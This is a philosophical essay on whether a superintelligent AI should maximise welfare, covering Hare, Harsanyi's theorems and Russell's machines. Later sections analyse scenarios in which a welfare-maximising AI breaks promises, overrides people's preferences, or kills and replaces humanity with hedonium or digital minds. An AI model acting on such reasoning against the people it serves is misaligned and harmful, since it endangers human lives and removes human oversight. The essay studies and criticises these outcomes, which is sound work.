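The argument from ability also comes from Hare, who distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level we follow simple rules we learned as children, and feel bad when we break them. At the critical level we work out what would be best for everyone affected. In one of his examples, a man has promised his children a picnic on the river when an old friend arrives from Australia and has only that afternoon to see the Oxford colleges. The rules conflict, and Hare thought only critical thinking could settle which to follow.

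Hare had several reasons for not wanting people to think critically all the time. Rules have to be simple enough to learn and general enough to fit new situations. Someone who decided everything afresh would be like a driver who had to work out at each moment how to turn the steering wheel. We are also often in a hurry, and we cheat, because we easily persuade ourselves that a convenient lie does no harm. Hare therefore wanted the rules to be deeply ingrained. He imagined smuggling a woman out of East Germany in his luggage and lying to the border guards. He would be sure that he ought to lie, but he thought he would be a worse man if he did not feel guilty about it.

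In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare described an "archangel", a being with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought but no human weaknesses. It would do all its moral thinking at the critical level and would need neither rules nor guilt. According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command*, R. M. Hare chose the figure to avoid talking about God, though he sometimes acknowledged that he was doing so. In *The point of view of the universe*, Williams (2009) objects that Sidgwick's standpoint makes people separate their theory from the dispositions that make up their moral identity. An archangel would not have this problem, because it would have no dispositions apart from its theory.

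A superintelligence looks like the nearest thing to an archangel that anyone could build, which suggests an argument:

1. People need moral rules, and the feelings that go with them, only because they are ignorant, hurried and biased.
2. A being without these weaknesses would do better to judge each act by its total results.
3. A superintelligence would be such a being, or close to it.

Therefore a superintelligence would have no reason to follow ordinary moral rules when breaking them would produce more welfare.

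The claim that a superintelligence would resemble the archangel needs qualifying. In his earlier book *The Language of Morals*, in a passage reprinted by peped, Hare argues that people need principles because our knowledge of the future is fragmentary and only probable. A superintelligence would know far more, but possible futures multiply quickly. If it has ten options at each step and the world can respond to each in ten ways, there are 100 possible histories after one step and 10⁴⁰ after twenty. Some of the responses may come from other AIs that are just as clever. Oesterheld, who wants machines to be consequentialist, grants in his essay on the website Reducing Suffering that even a superintelligent robot could not compute all the consequences of its acts, and he expects it to make rules for itself.

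A hypothetical case illustrates how accurate its predictions would have to be. Suppose that breaking a promise would do good on one occasion in a hundred, and an equal amount of harm on each of the other 99. Over 10,000 occasions, an agent that can tell which is which 95% of the time will break 95 promises rightly and 495 wrongly, so it would do better never to break one. Deciding case by case would do more good than harm only if the agent were right more than 99% of the time.

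The rule therefore remains useful as an agent becomes more intelligent, but only up to a point. A superintelligence would also choose rules to correct its own mistakes, which may differ from ours. Some human rules would stay useful because people who could not check its calculations would need to rely on its word, but this reason applies only where they could find out that it had broken its word.

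This weakens a common defence of utilitarianism. Critics invent cases in which torturing or killing an innocent person does the most good. Hare replies that such cases hardly ever occur, so we are right to bring people up to recoil from torture whatever the apparent reasons for it. Nagel accepts this reply for human beings, because it rests on the actual facts of human life. The reply does not apply to the archangel, which would know when it was in one of the rare cases. A powerful enough AI could also create such cases.

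The dispute is mostly about the word "only" in the claim about why people need rules. Nagel finds it very implausible that our revulsion at betraying someone is merely a product of useful training. He thinks loyalty, truthfulness and promises give reasons of their own, which come from the particular relationship. If the agent gives Ana's drug to Chloe, Ana's complaint is that the agent broke its promise. The agent could not answer that complaint by proving its figures were right, because she never disputed them.

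A defender of Hare can reply that we formed our feelings about broken promises among fallible people, so they are a poor guide to how an archangel should behave. This is a reasonable reply about feelings in strange cases, but it only shows that Ana's complaint might be an illusion. To show that it is one, Hare needs the further claim that impartial concern is the only source of moral reasons, which Sidgwick admitted he had not proved. Superhuman ability therefore adds no independent support for maximising welfare, since an AI with perfect foresight could use it just as well to keep every promise it made.

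### What a designer can state

Oesterheld's case for a utilitarian machine begins with an engineering problem:

1. Designers have to state a machine's goal precisely enough for a mind quite unlike ours to follow it.
2. Rules such as "do not kill" depend on distinctions that nobody can state that precisely.
3. The people a machine affects care about the results of its acts, and not about its motives or its rules.
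4. A machine that aims to satisfy everyone's preferences will not bring about results that nobody wants.

Therefore designers should give a machine that aim.

He means the distinctions between direct and indirect consequences, between doing harm and allowing it, and between intending a result and merely foreseeing it. Raising an arm and bending a finger becomes wrong when the hand holds a loaded gun, because of what happens next, so even a rule against killing picks out acts by their results. The rule also has to specify which results count. People tend to ignore effects that are distant in time, space or the chain of causes, and an AI might not think in causal chains.

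The difficulty is real, but Oesterheld's preferred goal shares it, since his own formula for that goal is incomputable. A designer can also draw a precise, if crude, line between doing and allowing by saying that a machine harms people when it leaves them worse off than they would have been if it had been switched off. By this definition, taking Ben's marrow is a harm and failing to cure Chloe is not. But the definition fails in other cases. A machine that had run a hospital for years could treat the patients badly and still leave them better off than if it had been switched off.

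Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, also argues for consequentialist machines, but grants that a programmer can express Kantian rules in a computable and consistent form. Della Foresta objects instead that such rules give no answer when two of them conflict, whereas consequentialism always does. In the paper's example, two networked self-driving cars are on a crowded motorway, one carrying five people and the other carrying one. A third car is about to hit the car with five. Whatever the car with five does alone, more than five people will probably be harmed. If the car with one passenger drives off the road, the car with five can swerve into the gap, and perhaps only the one passenger will be harmed. Two cars with the same impartial goal would choose this plan immediately, but a car designed to put its own passenger first would not leave the road.

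The example is a good argument for having cars share a rule, but it gives little support to maximizing total welfare, because Della Foresta counts only how many people each choice affects and harms. Always having an answer is also a weak reason to favor utilitarianism, since a strictly ranked list of rules, with a coin toss for ties, always has one too.

Hibbard (2015) makes the case mathematically in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. A utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, can express an agent's preferences if they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. If either condition fails, the agent may be unable to find a best option. Eckersley took the paradoxes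 of population ethics as a reason to leave gaps in the ranking. Hibbard thinks some non-human process will fill any gaps we leave.

Even if Hibbard is right about the gaps, it follows only that an AI should have some utility function, which need not measure anybody's welfare. Hibbard points out that the function could score each history by how many rules the AI breaks in it and how serious those rules are. An AI whose only rule was to keep promises would treat Ana.

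In Hibbard's main example, an AI police officer sees a hitman aiming at a victim. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm, so the officer may break it whether or not it shoots. Hibbard resolves the conflict by giving each combination of outcomes a value from 0 to 1. The value is 0.8 if the hitman dies and the victim is unhurt, and 0.2 if the victim dies and the hitman is unhurt. With Hibbard's probabilities, shooting has an expected value of 0.764 and holding fire has one of 0.36, so the officer shoots.

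Those values give the victim four times the weight of the hitman. If we keep the probabilities but count the two men equally (0.5 for each man who is unhurt, 0.25 if wounded, 0 if dead), holding fire scores 0.60 and shooting scores 0.55. An impartial welfare maximiser might still shoot, to protect the hitman's future victims. But it could not give the hitman's life less weight on the grounds that he is the aggressor. Hibbard does this, though he presents his numbers as part of a case for utilitarian ethics.

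Oesterheld's claim about what victims care about is more about morality than engineering. He writes that a powerful AI is like a force of nature, and that we do not ask whether a thunderstorm means well so long as it does us no harm. But an AI, unlike a thunderstorm, can make promises and ask for consent. If Ben's welfare falls from 5 to 3 because a machine held him down, he has a grievance that he would not have if illness had caused the same fall. A utilitarian counts that grievance as one more harm in the sum.

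Caring about results also doesn't imply caring about the total. Ben cares about what happens to him, and a total of 19 does not comfort him. Sidgwick found this gap in Mill's argument that, because each person desires his own happiness, the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together. Sidgwick pointed out that many desires, each for a different part of the general happiness, do not amount to anyone's desire for the whole.

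Oesterheld adds that an engineer who lives by moral rules need not build them into a machine, because most systems of rules do not cover the design of machines. But a rule against using people without their consent plausibly also covers building a machine that uses people this way.

Critics of utilitarian machines warn of dictatorship, of killing people for their organs, and of a world so happy that it is boring. The most attractive part of Oesterheld's case is his reply that a machine that satisfies preferences will not produce these things if nobody wants them. He also allows that if people want the machine to follow rules, it may have to act as though it does.

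Taken literally, the promise covers only what everybody rejects, and a machine could keep it without adding up gains and losses. It could maximise the welfare of the worst off, for example, or refuse any change that everyone opposed. Critics worry about cases where some people gain. Chloe wants the marrow, and Oesterheld accepts that stronger opposing preferences can outweigh people's wish to rule themselves.

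Ben would be safer if the machine also counted the preferences of everyone else who hates the idea of machines taking marrow by force. If there were enough of them, the total would favour leaving him alone. But a machine that counts preferences about other people's lives also has to count the majority's distaste for a minority's diet or sex life, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of Hare points out. The machine could ignore all such preferences, but then Ben would lose the protection they give him. Even if it counts them, he keeps his marrow only as long as enough other people object strongly enough.

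## Harsanyi's theorem and the case for adding up utilities

An agent can care equally about everyone without adding up everyone's welfare. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for adding up welfare, both based on how a rational person chooses under risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare took this step for granted. Harsanyi's arguments suit AI designers, many of whom already assume that a rational machine maximises expected utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists this among four common assumptions in the field. Another is that a machine serving several people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

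### Utilities from gambles

Harsanyi's utilities are numbers that describe how a person ranks gambles. Suppose Ana could be cured, recover partly or stay ill. We give the cure a utility of 1 and staying ill a utility of 0. If Ana is indifferent between a certain partial recovery and a 60% chance of the cure (with a 40% chance of staying ill), then partial recovery has a utility of 0.6. She ranks every other gamble by its expected utility, provided that her preferences satisfy four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, which Hibbard also requires: she can compare any two gambles, and her rankings never run in a circle. The other two are:

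- **Independence.** If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage.
- **Continuity.** If she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse. So no outcome is so bad that she would refuse even the tiniest risk of it for the sake of something better.

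### An equal chance of being anyone

In 1953 Harsanyi imagined an observer who has to choose a society without knowing who she will be in it. She has an equal chance of being each member, and will take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Harsanyi thought her preferences would match an impartial moral judgement, because she cannot favour herself.

If she satisfies the axioms, she maximises her expected utility. With n people, she has a 1/n chance of being each of them, so the expected utility of a society is

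(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

This is the average utility. For a fixed number of people, the society with the highest average also has the highest total.

When the observer imagines being Ana, she has to rank gambles as Ana would. The observer also has to judge how being Ana with a cure compares with being Chloe with a cure, and neither woman's own preferences determine the answer.

The philosopher John Rawls later used a similar device but argued that people who did not know their place in society would choose the arrangement in which the worst position was as good as possible. As a general rule for gambles, this violates continuity. Someone following it would choose a society with everyone at 5 over one with a million people at 100 and one person at 4. Rawls did not let his choosers use probabilities, whereas Harsanyi gives his observer equal probabilities to represent equal concern.

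### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's second result, published in 1955, does without the imaginary observer. It has three premises:

1. Each person's ranking of gambles satisfies the four axioms.
2. The social planner's ranking of gambles satisfies them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the planner.

These premises imply that the planner maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Economists call the third premise a Pareto principle. A stronger version adds that if a gamble is better for someone and worse for nobody, the planner prefers it, which ensures that every weight is positive.

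A case with two people shows why the planner has to add utilities. Suppose partial recovery has a utility of 0.6 for Ana and 0.5 for Chloe. The planner gives a utility of 1 to curing both and 0 to curing neither. What utility does the planner give to both recovering partly?

Compare two gambles on a coin toss. In the first, both women recover partly on heads and both stay ill on tails. In the second, only Ana recovers partly on heads and only Chloe does on tails. Each woman has the same 50% chance of partial recovery in both gambles, so each is indifferent between them. By the third premise, the planner is indifferent too. The two gambles therefore have the same expected utility for the planner:

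½ × M(both) + ½ × 0 = ½ × M(only Ana) + ½ × M(only Chloe)

Here M is the planner's utility. Doubling both sides shows that the value of helping both people equals the value of helping Ana plus the value of helping Chloe.

Now let w be the planner's utility for curing Ana while Chloe stays ill. Ana is indifferent between partial recovery and a 60% chance of a cure, and Chloe is unaffected, so the planner is indifferent as well. Hence M(only Ana) = 0.6w. If v is the value of curing only Chloe, the same reasoning gives M(only Chloe) = 0.5v, and so

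M(both) = 0.6w + 0.5v

With equal weights of 0.5, two partial recoveries score 0.55 and curing Ana alone scores 0.5, so the planner helps both. With weights of 0.8 for Ana and 0.2 for Chloe, two partial recoveries score 0.58 and curing Ana alone scores 0.8, so the planner cures Ana. Harsanyi's premises allow either set of weights.

The theorem is a serious challenge to anyone who wants a machine to maximise the expected value of something other than a sum of utilities. The earlier coin toss gives one of two people 100 and the other 0, while the safe option gives each of them 49. If these numbers are utilities, both people prefer the toss, because each can expect 50 from it. A machine that adds up the square roots of their final utilities would impose the safe option against both their preferences. Multiplying people's utilities leads to a similar conflict. If a coin toss cures both women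 or neither, the expected product is 0.5. If the toss decides which of them to cure, the product is always 0, although each woman has the same chance of a cure either way.

An egalitarian can answer that curing both or neither is better than curing exactly one, because it avoids inequality. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves accepts that someone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the third premise. Harsanyi's defenders can ask whom the extra equality benefits, since neither woman's prospects improve.

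Even with all its premises, the theorem only ranks outcomes, so it does not answer the rights objection to taking Ben's marrow.

### Diamond's coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967) argues against the premise that the planner should satisfy the axioms. Its example involves an indivisible good. Suppose there is one dose of a drug, and Ana and Chloe need it equally. Giving it to Ana is as good as giving it to Chloe, say 0.5 on the planner's scale. Tossing a coin then has an expected value of ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.5. The planner has no reason to toss the coin rather than give the dose to Ana, but most of us think the toss is fairer because it gives Chloe a chance.

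One reply is that we like coin tosses because we don't trust the people in charge. A toss prevents favouritism, so an unbiased machine would not need one. This distrust explains part of our reaction, but Chloe could still complain that she never had a chance, even if she knew that the machine was unbiased.

The philosopher John Broome replies that unfairness is itself a harm to the person who suffers it. Going without the drug after a fair coin toss is then a different outcome from going without it when there was no toss. If going without is worth 0 to Chloe after a fair toss and −0.1 without one, then with equal weights, simply giving Ana the drug scores 0.45 and the toss scores 0.5. The planner can therefore prefer the toss without violating any axiom.

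I think this is the best reply, but it makes the theorem harder to prove and less informative. The proof above assumes that any outcome for Ana can occur together with any outcome for Chloe. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend this assumption by arguing that ethics can consider merely possible situations. But there is no possible situation in which Ana receives the drug without a toss and Chloe loses a fair toss for it. Other proofs avoid the assumption, but then the weights may not be unique. If unfairness is a harm, then perhaps being held down to have one's marrow taken is also a harm. A designer cannot use the theorem to determine how large either harm is.

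Another option is to drop the independence axiom for the planner. The planner can then value the toss directly, but if the coin favours Ana, the planner seems to be back where it started, choosing between giving her the drug and tossing a coin. It would have to keep tossing forever unless it counts the fact that there has already been a fair toss, which is the same fact Broome includes in the outcome.

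### Are these utilities welfare?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept the mathematics but deny that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, but Harsanyi adds up numbers derived from people's preferences between gambles, which may not rise in proportion to welfare. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. A planner who adds up utilities then prefers two people with welfare of 5 each to one with 10 and another with 0, although total welfare is the same. The planner satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises but gives priority to the worse off.

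Harsanyi's theorem links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. If it is reasonable for individuals to be cautious about risks to their own welfare, the planner should be equally averse to inequality between people. The planner should add up welfare if individuals should be neutral about those risks.

To reach classical utilitarianism, we need the further premise that one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when its expected welfare is higher. Broome calls this Bernoulli's hypothesis and finds it implausible at first sight, because it implies that you should stake all your future welfare on any bet slightly better than double or nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk offer some indirect support for it. If the planner is impartial, the theorem implies that the right attitude to risk is the same for everyone, and they think risk neutrality then stands out because it is symmetrical.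 But the same moderate caution could also be right for everyone.

Broome also suggests that welfare may have no natural unit, which would let us make the hypothesis true by definition. Welfare may be like the size of a box. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to height, surface area or volume. We would then be free to choose a unit of welfare, and could conveniently use gambles to define one. Greaves argues that before the 1940s "well-being" did not clearly refer to any one of the possible measures, and calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup".

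We could also define the unit of utility by asking how many years in one state of health are worth a year in another, or by counting the smallest steps in pleasure that a person can notice. These measures may disagree with each other and with the measure based on gambles.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) reply to Sen more formally. They begin with a utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk, based on a sum of utilities that doesn't come from Harsanyi's theorem. They assume that this ranking can be extended to gambles while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions. They then prove that any planner who meets the conditions ranks outcomes by a weighted version of the original sum. Sen could reject the assumption about extending the ranking, since he disputes that the same numbers should apply to both certain outcomes and gambles.

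Broome and Greaves have a good answer if welfare has no unit of its own, but a much weaker one for a hedonist who believes that one pain is twice as bad as another regardless of which gambles anyone would accept. A designer who wanted an AI to maximise pleasure in Bentham's sense would still have to defend Bernoulli's hypothesis. The problem is smaller for preference utilitarians such as Harsanyi, who care about what people want and use gambles to measure how much they want it.

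### Whose utility counts for how much?

The theorem does not determine how much weight each person's utility gets. Weymark (2012), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, calls the rules that Harsanyi derived "weighted utilitarian" for this reason. A machine that gave its owner a weight of 0.99 and divided the remaining 0.01 among everyone else would satisfy every premise.

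Harsanyi thought equal weights followed from the idea of having an equal chance of being anyone. In a passage from his 1955 paper, quoted in *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, he says that rational impersonal preferences lead to average utility "without any additional ethical postulates". But the equal chance is itself an ethical postulate, though an attractive one. Without it, we can instead assume impartiality, meaning that swapping two people's levels of welfare makes an outcome neither better nor worse. The planner then has to know when Ana and Chloe are at the same level, which their choices among gambles do not reveal.

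Harsanyi replied that a rational planner must act as if it could compare people, much as a rational gambler must act as if she had probabilities in mind. This is true, but it is also true of a planner who always favours Ana. The philosopher Jake Nebel discusses a bolder suggestion by Broome, that amounts of people's good are defined so that they add up to the general good. Nebel rejects it and prefers the view that people can be compared in some independent way. Broome's suggestion would also be of little use to a designer, who would need to know which outcomes are better overall before comparing Ana with Chloe.

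### Different beliefs and different populations

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an example in which they don't. A robot looks after two children. Alice wants to go to the cinema and is sure it will rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and is sure it will be sunny. The robot can please both by promising the cinema if it rains and the beach if it doesn't.

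Critch, Russell and Desai proved a general version of this result in 2018, in which the weight on each person's utility has to shift over time towards those whose predictions come true. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and she gives rain a 90% chance while he gives it 20%. If it rains, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.2, so Alice gets about 82% of the influence and Bob 18%. If it doesn't rain, Bob gets about 89%. Both accept the arrangement in advance because each expects to gain from it. Russell (2022), in *CHAI 2022 Progress Report*, describes the result as a strict generalisation of Harsanyi's theorem.

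This is an uncomfortable rule to give a superintelligence. People with poor information would lose influence through no fault of their own, and a machine that forecast better than any of them could often predict who would. The machine could instead use its own probabilities and keep the weights fixed. One argument for this, which Greaves mentions, is that people have authority over their tastes but not over the facts. But the machine would then sometimes overrule everyone. If Alice and Bob both wanted to bet their savings against each other on the weather, it would calculate no expected gain for the two of them together and might refuse.

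The theorem does not compare populations of different sizes either. It assumes a fixed list of people, for whom total and average utility give the same ranking. The two rankings can differ once a machine can create people. Harsanyi's observer would choose the highest average if she were certain to be one of the people who exist. If she might also be one of a fixed number of possible people who never exist, and never existing counts as zero, she would choose the highest total. Neither version follows from the axioms. Russell suspects that "some fundamental axioms" are missing, and thinks we need to find them before machines make decisions that affect population size.

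### Russell's machines

Russell wants to build machines without a fixed goal. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out three principles from his book. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it does not know at first what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. Because it is uncertain, it has reason to ask questions and to let people switch it off.

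In the book, Russell presents adding up everyone's preferences with equal weights as a plausible approach for a machine that serves more than one person, and he uses Harsanyi's theorem to support it. The slides for his talk *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2019) also cite the theorem. Both note that it assumes shared beliefs.

Real people do not satisfy the axioms. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) points out that a machine watching someone lose at chess should not conclude that they wanted to lose. The machine has to work out what they would choose if they made no mistakes, and the theorem applies only to these corrected preferences.

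Russell is fairly optimistic about comparing different people's utilities. He grants that Alice would behave the same way whether a lollipop and a pinprick were worth +1 and −1 to her or +1,000 and −1,000. But if her brain and Bob's respond to a lollipop in nearly the same way, he finds it odd to insist that one of them enjoys it a thousand times more. He also suggests using time as a common measure, by comparing lollipops and pinpricks with five extra minutes in an airport. Russell expects people's scales to differ, though not usually by very large factors, and thinks machines could start with rough estimates and improve them. This seems reasonable for humans, whose brains are similar. But five minutes matter more to someone about to miss a flight, so comparisons based on time also need some correction.

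Preferences about other people cause more trouble. Let a be Alice's own well-being and b Bob's, leaving aside how each feels about the other. Russell represents Alice's utility as a + cb and Bob's as b + da, where c and d measure how much each cares about the other. The sum is

(1 + d)a + (1 + c)b

If Bob is indifferent to Alice (d = 0) and Alice enjoys his suffering a little (c = −0.5), his well-being counts half as much as hers. If she hates him enough (c = −2), the sum becomes a − b, so the machine tries to make Bob miserable. If Bob instead cares about Alice (d = 0.5) and she does not care about him (c = 0), her well-being counts one and a half times as much as his. Russell accepts that Bob may then end up with less, but notes that this seems less unfair if Alice is Bob's newborn daughter.

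Harsanyi wanted to leave out preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, and Russell agrees that designers may put "a (cautious) thumb on the scales of justice". This is sensible, but it conflicts with the theorem if we apply the theorem to what people actually want. Suppose Alice and Bob hate each other, with c and d both −2. Each would welcome a change that took one point of well-being from both of them, since each counts their own loss as −1 and the other's as +2. The stronger Pareto principle requires the planner to make the change. A machine that ignores malice would refuse, so it would be following a moral judgement that does not come from the theorem.

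Russell's texts differ on which preferences to ignore. The slides propose giving zero weight to sadism, pride and envy. In the book, Russell says pride and envy work mathematically in roughly the same way as sadism, because a person who cares about relative status gains when others lose. But he hesitates to ignore them because they are so common and may be essential to self-esteem. *If We Succeed* lists evil preferences, relative preferences and comparisons between people as open research problems.

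Russell denies that he wants to install a single set of values. In *Human-Compatible AI* (Gardels), he argues that even a simple utilitarian AI would respect a plurality of values. A decision that affected only Chinese people would reflect their preferences, and the same would hold for Americans. If a decision affected both, somebody would have to make trade-offs, whether a machine or the United Nations.

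A machine of Russell's kind could discover that it had misunderstood what people want, whereas a machine programmed with a fixed list of goods or theory of happiness would have no reason to check. But Russell's machine is uncertain about what people's preferences are, not about whether to add them up. It is also not fully universalist, because its objective covers only human preferences, so an animal's pain matters only as far as humans care about it.

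Russell also tells Gardels that if someone's religious belief requires killing another person, that person's right to life outweighs the belief "every time". Adding up everyone's preferences with equal weight does not guarantee this, because enough believers with strong enough preferences could outweigh one victim. Russell describes the right as an upper limit on the weight such beliefs can have. A designer who wanted the machine to respect that limit would have to add it to the sum.

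## Whether a welfare maximiser would replace humanity

Russell's machines serve human preferences, so they have a reason to keep humans alive. A machine that maximised the welfare of every sentient being might have a reason to replace them:

1. The machine's goal is the largest possible total of welfare, whoever has it.
2. Some minds that the machine could build would get more welfare from the same resources than humans do.
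3. Resources are limited, so whatever keeps humans alive could support those minds instead.
4. Humans contribute nothing to other beings' welfare that the machine could not provide more cheaply without them.

Therefore the machine would give all the resources to the other minds, and humans would die out.

A small difference in efficiency is enough. Suppose humans get x% of all resources, and each unit yields 1 point of welfare in a human or k points in another mind. The total is then

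x + k(100 − x)

If k is greater than 1, every unit taken from humans raises the total, so the best value of x is zero. This holds whether k is 1.01 or 1,000. Humans might keep something if each extra unit of resources benefited the other minds less, but the machine could avoid these diminishing returns by making more copies, each of which would gain as much as the last.

An AI that maximises welfare might kill everyone without disliking us. Knutsson (2019), a philosopher who compares versions of utilitarianism, lists several ways this could happen. The AI might use up what we need to live while it pursues larger goals, turn us into raw material or fuel, or kill us because we could interfere with its plans.

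### From the utility monster to hedonium

Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gains enormously more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it. Utilitarianism seems to require that we all be sacrificed to it, which Nozick considered an embarrassment for the theory. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, add a point from Derek Parfit. It is hard to imagine one life millions of times as worth living as the best human life, but a utilitarian sum treats such a life the same as millions of good lives, which are easy to imagine.

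Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an all-powerful genie that will return in fifty years and enforce whatever consistent moral principles we give it, throughout the universe and for ever. If we have none ready, it will adopt the first coherent theory anyone proposes. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that does exactly what people tell it to. If we gave it hedonistic utilitarianism, it would fill the universe with identical copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible.

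What a welfare maximiser would build depends on how we define pleasure. Neuroscientists have found "hotspots" in the human brain that make sensations feel pleasant. If pleasure means only this feeling in humans, we would survive, perhaps lying motionless in permanent bliss. If it means any reward signal, the maximiser would replace us with trillions of tiny programs, each raising its signal as high as it can. Identical copies are worth making only if each one counts separately, and the welfare function has to specify whether it does.

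Unlike the genie, which takes its instructions literally, a superintelligence might understand that its designers wanted something other than what they said. The replacement argument still applies to designers who mean exactly what they say. If they really want the greatest total pleasure, filling the universe with tiny ecstatic minds would be a correct way to carry out their goal.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses a similar outcome for an AI whose designers tell it to do whatever is morally right. If the AI concluded that hedonistic utilitarianism was true, it might turn everything within reach into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. Simulating human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, Bostrom wrote, so "a likely consequence is that we all die" (quoted in Häggström, *Superintelligence odds and ends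 II*, 2014).

### Super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom find "monster" an offensive word for a being that might lead a wonderful life. They prefer "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more welfare than a human from the same resources, and they describe nine ways digital minds could become one.

Some of these reduce the resources each life needs. Software can be copied quickly, and a digital mind needs no housing, medicine or food. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than we do. Speed adds less to the total than it seems to, because a mind running twice as fast needs about twice the hardware, which could instead run two slower minds. But it would let one mind fit thousands of years of experience into a calendar year.

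Other ways depend on what welfare is. A hedonist can expect engineered minds to feel more pleasure than we do, because evolution had more use for intense pain than for intense pleasure. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few moments in a fire, but no single meal or mating improves those chances nearly as much. An engineer could make pleasures as strong as the worst pains. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, an engineer could make minds whose only preference is trivially satisfied, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. Humans have little protection even if welfare consists of goods such as friendship and knowledge, because digital minds could have more friends, keep them longer and know more.

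If welfare rises more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, a welfare maximiser would do best to create a vast number of tiny minds; if it rises faster, a few gigantic ones. Human-sized minds would be the most efficient only by coincidence, and even then much of the human brain handles tasks, such as processing fine visual detail, that seem to add little to welfare.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom's list mixes up cases where one being can outweigh a human because it gains more with cases where many beings can outweigh a human through their numbers. The difference is irrelevant to a machine that adds up welfare, but it matters a great deal to someone who would give a drug to whoever needs it most and still denies that many small benefits can outweigh one person's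 death.

Experts also disagree about whether super-beneficiaries will appear. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) collected forecasts from specialists, many of whom doubted that anyone could build a super-beneficiary within ten years of the first digital mind. Some saw no commercial reason to try, and some questioned whether a capacity for welfare 1,000 times a human's makes sense. A superintelligence whose goal is welfare would not need a commercial reason. The second doubt is more serious, but Parfit's large population avoids it, since each member need not be happier than a happy human.

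People who reject utilitarianism face a milder version of the problem. Suppose a government pays everyone an equal basic income, and digital minds qualify. If they multiply fast enough, the payment falls below what a human needs to live. If the government instead pays by need, it has to choose between supporting a human for a day and a digital mind for a year. If each mind had one vote, digital minds would soon be the majority. Shulman and Bostrom point out that avoiding these results means favouring humans or limiting how fast digital minds reproduce, and that similar limits on humans would infringe a liberty we value.

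### If only suffering counts

Some philosophers, called negative utilitarians, think that only suffering matters, so the right act is the one that leaves the least of it. A machine with this goal seems to have an easy solution, which is to kill everyone painlessly. R. N. Smart published this objection, known as the world destruction argument, in English in 1958.

Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarians, who often use the argument against their negative rivals, have the same problem. Suppose a machine can bring about any of three futures:

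| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans stay | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Nobody is left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other minds replace humans | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |

A traditional utilitarian AI, which maximises total happiness minus suffering, would replace humanity with happier beings. It would destroy even a paradise with no suffering if the replacements would be very slightly happier in total. A negative utilitarian AI, which aims only to minimise suffering, would choose a world with no sentient beings at all.

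Knutsson finds the traditional machine's choice harder to defend. Killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a police officer shoots someone who is about to murder a bystander. Killing in order to create happy strangers has no such excuse. This is persuasive about motives, but the victims in the two cases are different. The officer shoots the attacker, while the negative utilitarian machine kills everybody, including people who are glad to be alive. (Knutsson denies that positive welfare exists, so on his view their gladness does not count in favour of sparing them.)

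Killing all humans would not be enough for a machine that aimed to minimise suffering, because wild animals would still suffer, and there might be more of them without us. If it killed those as well, sentient life could evolve again, or aliens could spread suffering elsewhere. An AI that expanded through space might also create sentient beings as it went. Knutsson gives these as reasons to doubt that killing everyone would minimise suffering. On these grounds, a human with a pathogen would have more reason to hold back than a superintelligence, which could stay behind and keep the planet empty.

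Häggström describes a case in which even an ordinary hedonistic machine chooses an empty world. It might discover that every possible life contains more suffering than pleasure, and that evolution has led us to overestimate how happy we are. The highest possible total of pleasure minus suffering would then be zero, reached only when no one exists to feel either.

### Doubts about digital minds

Doubt about whether digital minds would be conscious protects humans from replacement only if it is very strong. Digital minds might feel nothing, in which case a universe full of them would contain no welfare and replacing us would be a disastrous mistake for a welfare maximiser. But suppose they would be 1,000 times as efficient as humans at producing welfare if conscious, and would produce none if not. A 1% chance that they are conscious then makes their expected welfare ten times ours for the same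 resources. Humans come out ahead only if the chance is below 0.1%.

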